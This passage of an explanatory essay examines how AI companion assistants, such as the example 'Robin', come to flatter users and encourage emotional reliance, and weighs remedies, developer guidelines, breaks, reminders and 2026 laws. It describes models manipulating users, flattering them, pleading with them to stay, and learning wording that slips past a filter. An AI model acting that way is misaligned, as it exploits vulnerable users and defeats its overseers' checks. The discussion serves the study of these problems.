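The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding the model for approval and use. If a reply's score doesn't depend on whether the user returns, training can't directly favour replies that bring users back. The developer would also have to ignore return visits when choosing between finished versions. Replacing users with paid raters isn't enough, because raters like flattery too. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the closest we have to a test, but OpenAI withdrew the whole update, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up reward had contributed.

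Disregarding hearts and return visits would lose information, because they often mean that the assistant helped. A company could still track return visits as a warning sign. If a new version brought people back more often without solving more of their problems, staff would have to find out why before releasing it.

Developers can instead keep the approval signal and filter out replies they object to. A second model reads each reply and penalises flattery, or lines like "I'm glad I was here for you tonight". Williams and colleagues tried something similar on the models that had learned to manipulate simulated users. They mixed safety examples into training, and separately had another language model veto problematic replies before the model being trained could learn from them. These measures helped in some tasks and backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

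Training could favour wording that a filter misses. Suppose a filter removes every copy of Robin's signature line but misses a vaguer one, "We got through tonight, didn't we?" This line appears in 2% of replies, and the reward model always scores it highest. If Robin learns only from the best of four drafts, as in the earlier example, the vaguer line appears in about 8% of replies after one round (1 − 0.98⁴), 28% after two, 73% after three and 99% after four. This can happen even if the model has no information about the filter. Developers could use a second detector, kept out of training, to check whether the behaviour has disappeared or only changed its wording. A stricter filter would catch more, but it would also remove ordinary kindness, such as "I'm sorry tonight is so hard."

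Rewarding what users endorse later would address the cause more directly. In the earlier example, 75% of the plain version's users and 60% of the signature version's users said that their time with Robin had been good for them. The standard deviation of these yes-or-no answers is about 0.47, so d is 0.15 / 0.47, or about 0.32, and the company would need about 160 answers per version to detect the difference. If one user in fifty answers the survey, it would have to give each version to about 8,000 people.

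Small differences are much harder to detect. To find a one-percentage-point difference, the company would need about 35,000 answers per version, or 1.75 million users. It could detect a one-point change in a 20% return rate with about 26,000 users, because the software logs every visit. A company could therefore learn that people were coming back more often long before it learned that they regretted it. The users who are fondest of the AI may also be the most likely to answer.

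Developers can also adjust warmth inside the model, as Kirk and colleagues did with a steering vector in their month-long trial. People who talked to the colder versions were less sad when the conversations ended, but they also felt less understood and their mood improved less.

This control also can't adjust Robin's jokes, interest in the user and claims to have feelings separately. It doesn't affect what the warmth depends on either, so a cooler Robin could still be warmest when the user mentions a rival assistant.

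### Socioaffective alignment

Developers usually try to make an assistant do what its users want, which is a poor target if the assistant changes what they want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), propose judging an AI by how it behaves within its relationship with a user, where each influences the other. They describe three dilemmas: how to balance the user's immediate and long-term well-being, protect their autonomy, and reconcile AI companionship with their wish to keep their human relationships.

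The woman who wrote to Robin before her scan could face all three. Robin's comfort helps her sleep tonight but may keep her from learning that the dread passes without it. After a month of such nights, she may want to open the app partly because of the effect it has had on her. Each time she writes to Robin, she also has less reason to ring her sister.

The proposal explains why satisfied users aren't enough, but it is hard to turn into a reward. If Robin's preferences have changed, the developers have to decide whether to trust the earlier ones or the later ones. Neither choice is clearly better, because she may have been wrong to distrust AI at the start and may be wrong to adore it now. Asking her during a break from the app is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't settle which preferences to trust.

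### What developers tell their models to be

Some developers write a description of how a model should behave and train the model towards it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) is such a description for Anthropic's Claude models. It says Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

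Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. "We don't return to such friends because we feel a compulsion to," they write, but because these friends make our lives better. This resembles the distinction between wanting and liking.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency as one of them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and shouldn't take one just because it thinks the user would like to hear it. OpenAI had already stated explicitly in 2025 that the model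 should support and respect users' ties to other people.

The new Spec also warns against going too far the other way. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model may point out what a user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. If the woman has written to Robin every night for a month, Robin could ask whether the chats are helping her sleep, but it shouldn't cut her off because it expects her to regret them.

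Both documents therefore rely on what the user would think on reflection, which is close to the criterion of endorsement. But a model that has access only to tonight's conversation can't detect that this is the thirtieth such night. The documents also guide only the model's behaviour, not the company's choices. An earlier version of OpenAI's document, the *Model Spec* of October 2025, prohibited the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading, and the model should tell him that the free plan may be enough. A model could follow that rule while the company still released whichever version brought the most people back.

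There is little public evidence about how well models follow their developers' guidelines. Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* attributes ChatGPT's behaviour partly to design decisions and partly to how these generalise, sometimes in unintended ways.

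In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to improve its replies in conversations involving emotional reliance, self-harm and other mental health emergencies. Search Engine Journal reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how common bad replies still are. An 80% reduction could mean a fall from 50 bad replies in 100 to 10, or from 5 to 1. The figures also depend on OpenAI's idea of a good reply, and don't show that users became less dependent. OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing for new models. If it published the results for every release, outsiders could at least see whether the models' replies were improving.

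### Breaks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for one day (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). The two-week group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

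This is good evidence that a break can help, but it probably didn't help by weakening a bond with AI. About 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. They also knew how long the break would last, so some may have felt less lonely because they expected to.

During a break, the woman might learn that she can fall asleep without Robin, even if she still associates Robin with relief. A break that the app imposes at one in the morning could leave her alone with her fear, so it would be better to let her choose the time in advance. ChatGPT has a similar feature for teenagers, Quiet Hours, which lets parents block access at set times.

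### Reminders that the assistant is a machine

Lawmakers like reminders because they are cheap and don't restrict anyone. Whether they should reduce conditioning depends on how conditioning works.

| Explanation | What draws the user to Robin | Likely effect of a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional account | She believes that Robin helps her | Small, since a machine can help, but larger if she thought Robin cared about her |
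| Dual-process account | She also links the icon with relief | May change her opinion but leaves the link |
| Misattribution | She mistakes her relief for a reaction to Robin | Small, unless it tells her where the feeling came from |
| Operant conditioning | Writing to Robin eases her fear | None, as long as writing still works |

On the propositional account, telling a user that "Robin praises nearly every business plan" should work better than reminding her that Robin is an AI. She already knows Robin is an AI, but the more specific message gives her a reason to discount the praise.

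There seems to be no trial of repeated reminders that a companion is an AI among people who have used one for months. The existing evidence isn't encouraging. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, people grew closer to their partner even when they believed it was an AI, and Namvarpour and colleagues found guilt and grief among young users who knew their companion was artificial.

Timing is another problem because some laws require a reminder only after three hours of continuous use. Someone who talks to Robin for twenty minutes every night never sees one, despite spending about 120 hours with it in a year.

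### Exits and updates

Removing pleas to stay is easier. De Freitas and colleagues found none in the well-being app Flourish, so a company can evidently run a companion app without them. In their experiment, the pleas kept people talking only a little longer and the harshest ones put people off the app, so dropping the harshest pleas might even benefit the company.

Leaving a companion app for good is harder than ending a conversation. Namvarpour and colleagues want companies to let users control what a companion remembers and take their data with them, and to offer emotional as well as technical help with leaving. These changes would make it easier to switch to another app, which is one reason companies may resist them.

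Companies could also change personas gradually, since sudden updates have caused grief. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a user fully expects comfort (V = 1) and αβ is 0.2, as before. If the comfort stops suddenly, the gap between what she expects and what she gets is 1. If the comfort fades evenly over thirty sessions, her expectation falls too, and the gap never exceeds about 0.17.

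But the rule describes learning, and grief may not follow it. Users who grieved after an update felt that their companion had become someone else, and users could still come to notice this after a slow change. A company that changed Robin without telling anyone would also be manipulating its users, even if it meant well. Announcing the change and offering both versions for a while would be more honest, but the company would then have to keep running a model it considers harmful.

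### The law in December 2026

Four laws bear most directly on the problem.

| Law | In force since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | No subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Tell users at the start, and every three hours of continued use, that they aren't talking to a human; have a protocol for signs of suicidal thoughts |
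| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Tell users that the companion is an AI if they could reasonably think it human; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; have a protocol on suicide and self-harm |
| China's Interim Measures on human-like AI | July 2026 | Identify distress, intervene in crises, limit excessive use and give users control over their data |

California came closest to regulating conditioning by name. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", or from encouraging more use. The requirement was still in the bill when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed it in July 2025, and a later analysis by the California Legislature used the psychologists' term, a "variable reinforcement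 schedule". Datamation's *California's AI Chatbot Bill Could Change Everything* reports that legislators then dropped the requirement before the bill became law on 13 October.

The amendments weakened other parts of the bill too. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies now have to send reminders every three hours only to users they know are minors, and they report on themselves instead of being checked by outside auditors. Some supporters withdrew as a result. The final law does let people sue if a company's violation injures them. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

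The lost ban might not have achieved much. Robin is kind every time, so a rule against unpredictable rewards would not have applied to it, although the rule might have covered the button that replaces one reply with another. The clause on encouraging more use addressed the problem more directly, but it was so broad that it could have covered a companion that asked how the scan went.

The EU's ban would be very hard to apply to a small increase in fondness across millions of users. It covers techniques that distort people's behaviour, even if the company didn't intend that effect. But a regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive, that it appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and that it led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Significant harm must also be at least reasonably likely. A related ban covers systems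 that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't mention loneliness.

China's rules are the most ambitious. Five government bodies published them on 10 April 2026. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists emotional dependency among the risks that led to them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) said of the draft that much would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final rules apply to sustained emotional interaction and exclude customer service, workplace, education and research tools, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*.

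That distinction is sensible, but people also form relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT. Limits on excessive use are crude too, because they would interrupt a contented user who talks for hours and miss someone who can't stop opening the app for ten minutes every night.

### The case against restriction

Making assistants colder could make them less helpful. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no such loss in practical help, but its participants were paid to come back every weekday. A frightened person who gets a formal reply may close the app and miss the advice. Askell and Carlsmith think an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. They also worry that a model trained to follow a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense.

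Restrictions can also hurt people who are already attached. A new law could suddenly cut someone off from an AI companion she has confided in for two years. Legislators could reduce this harm by applying the strictest rules to new users first and requiring companies to give notice before they change or shut down a companion.

Adults may also want such bonds. Cheong and colleagues asked thirteen researchers which chatbot features companies should turn off. Few stood out as clear risks, mainly humanlike presentation and sycophancy. Even then, some of the researchers thought users should be free to choose an emotionally responsive system.

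In August 2026, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that the company could do the same for adults but chooses not to because harmful features are profitable. He is right that OpenAI could do it, but that doesn't establish the motive, since many societies let adults take risks that they don't allow children to take.

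After months with a warm companion, a user's choices may partly result from its warmth. Companies could allow for this while still respecting those choices by asking new users how warm they want the assistant to be, and asking again after a break. The answer would probably matter more for some features than for others. Few people would ask for a companion that becomes tender only when they mention a rival, so banning that would take away very little, whereas banning companions that express affection would take away much more. The evidence that affection harms the average adult is weak, since four weeks of warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health.
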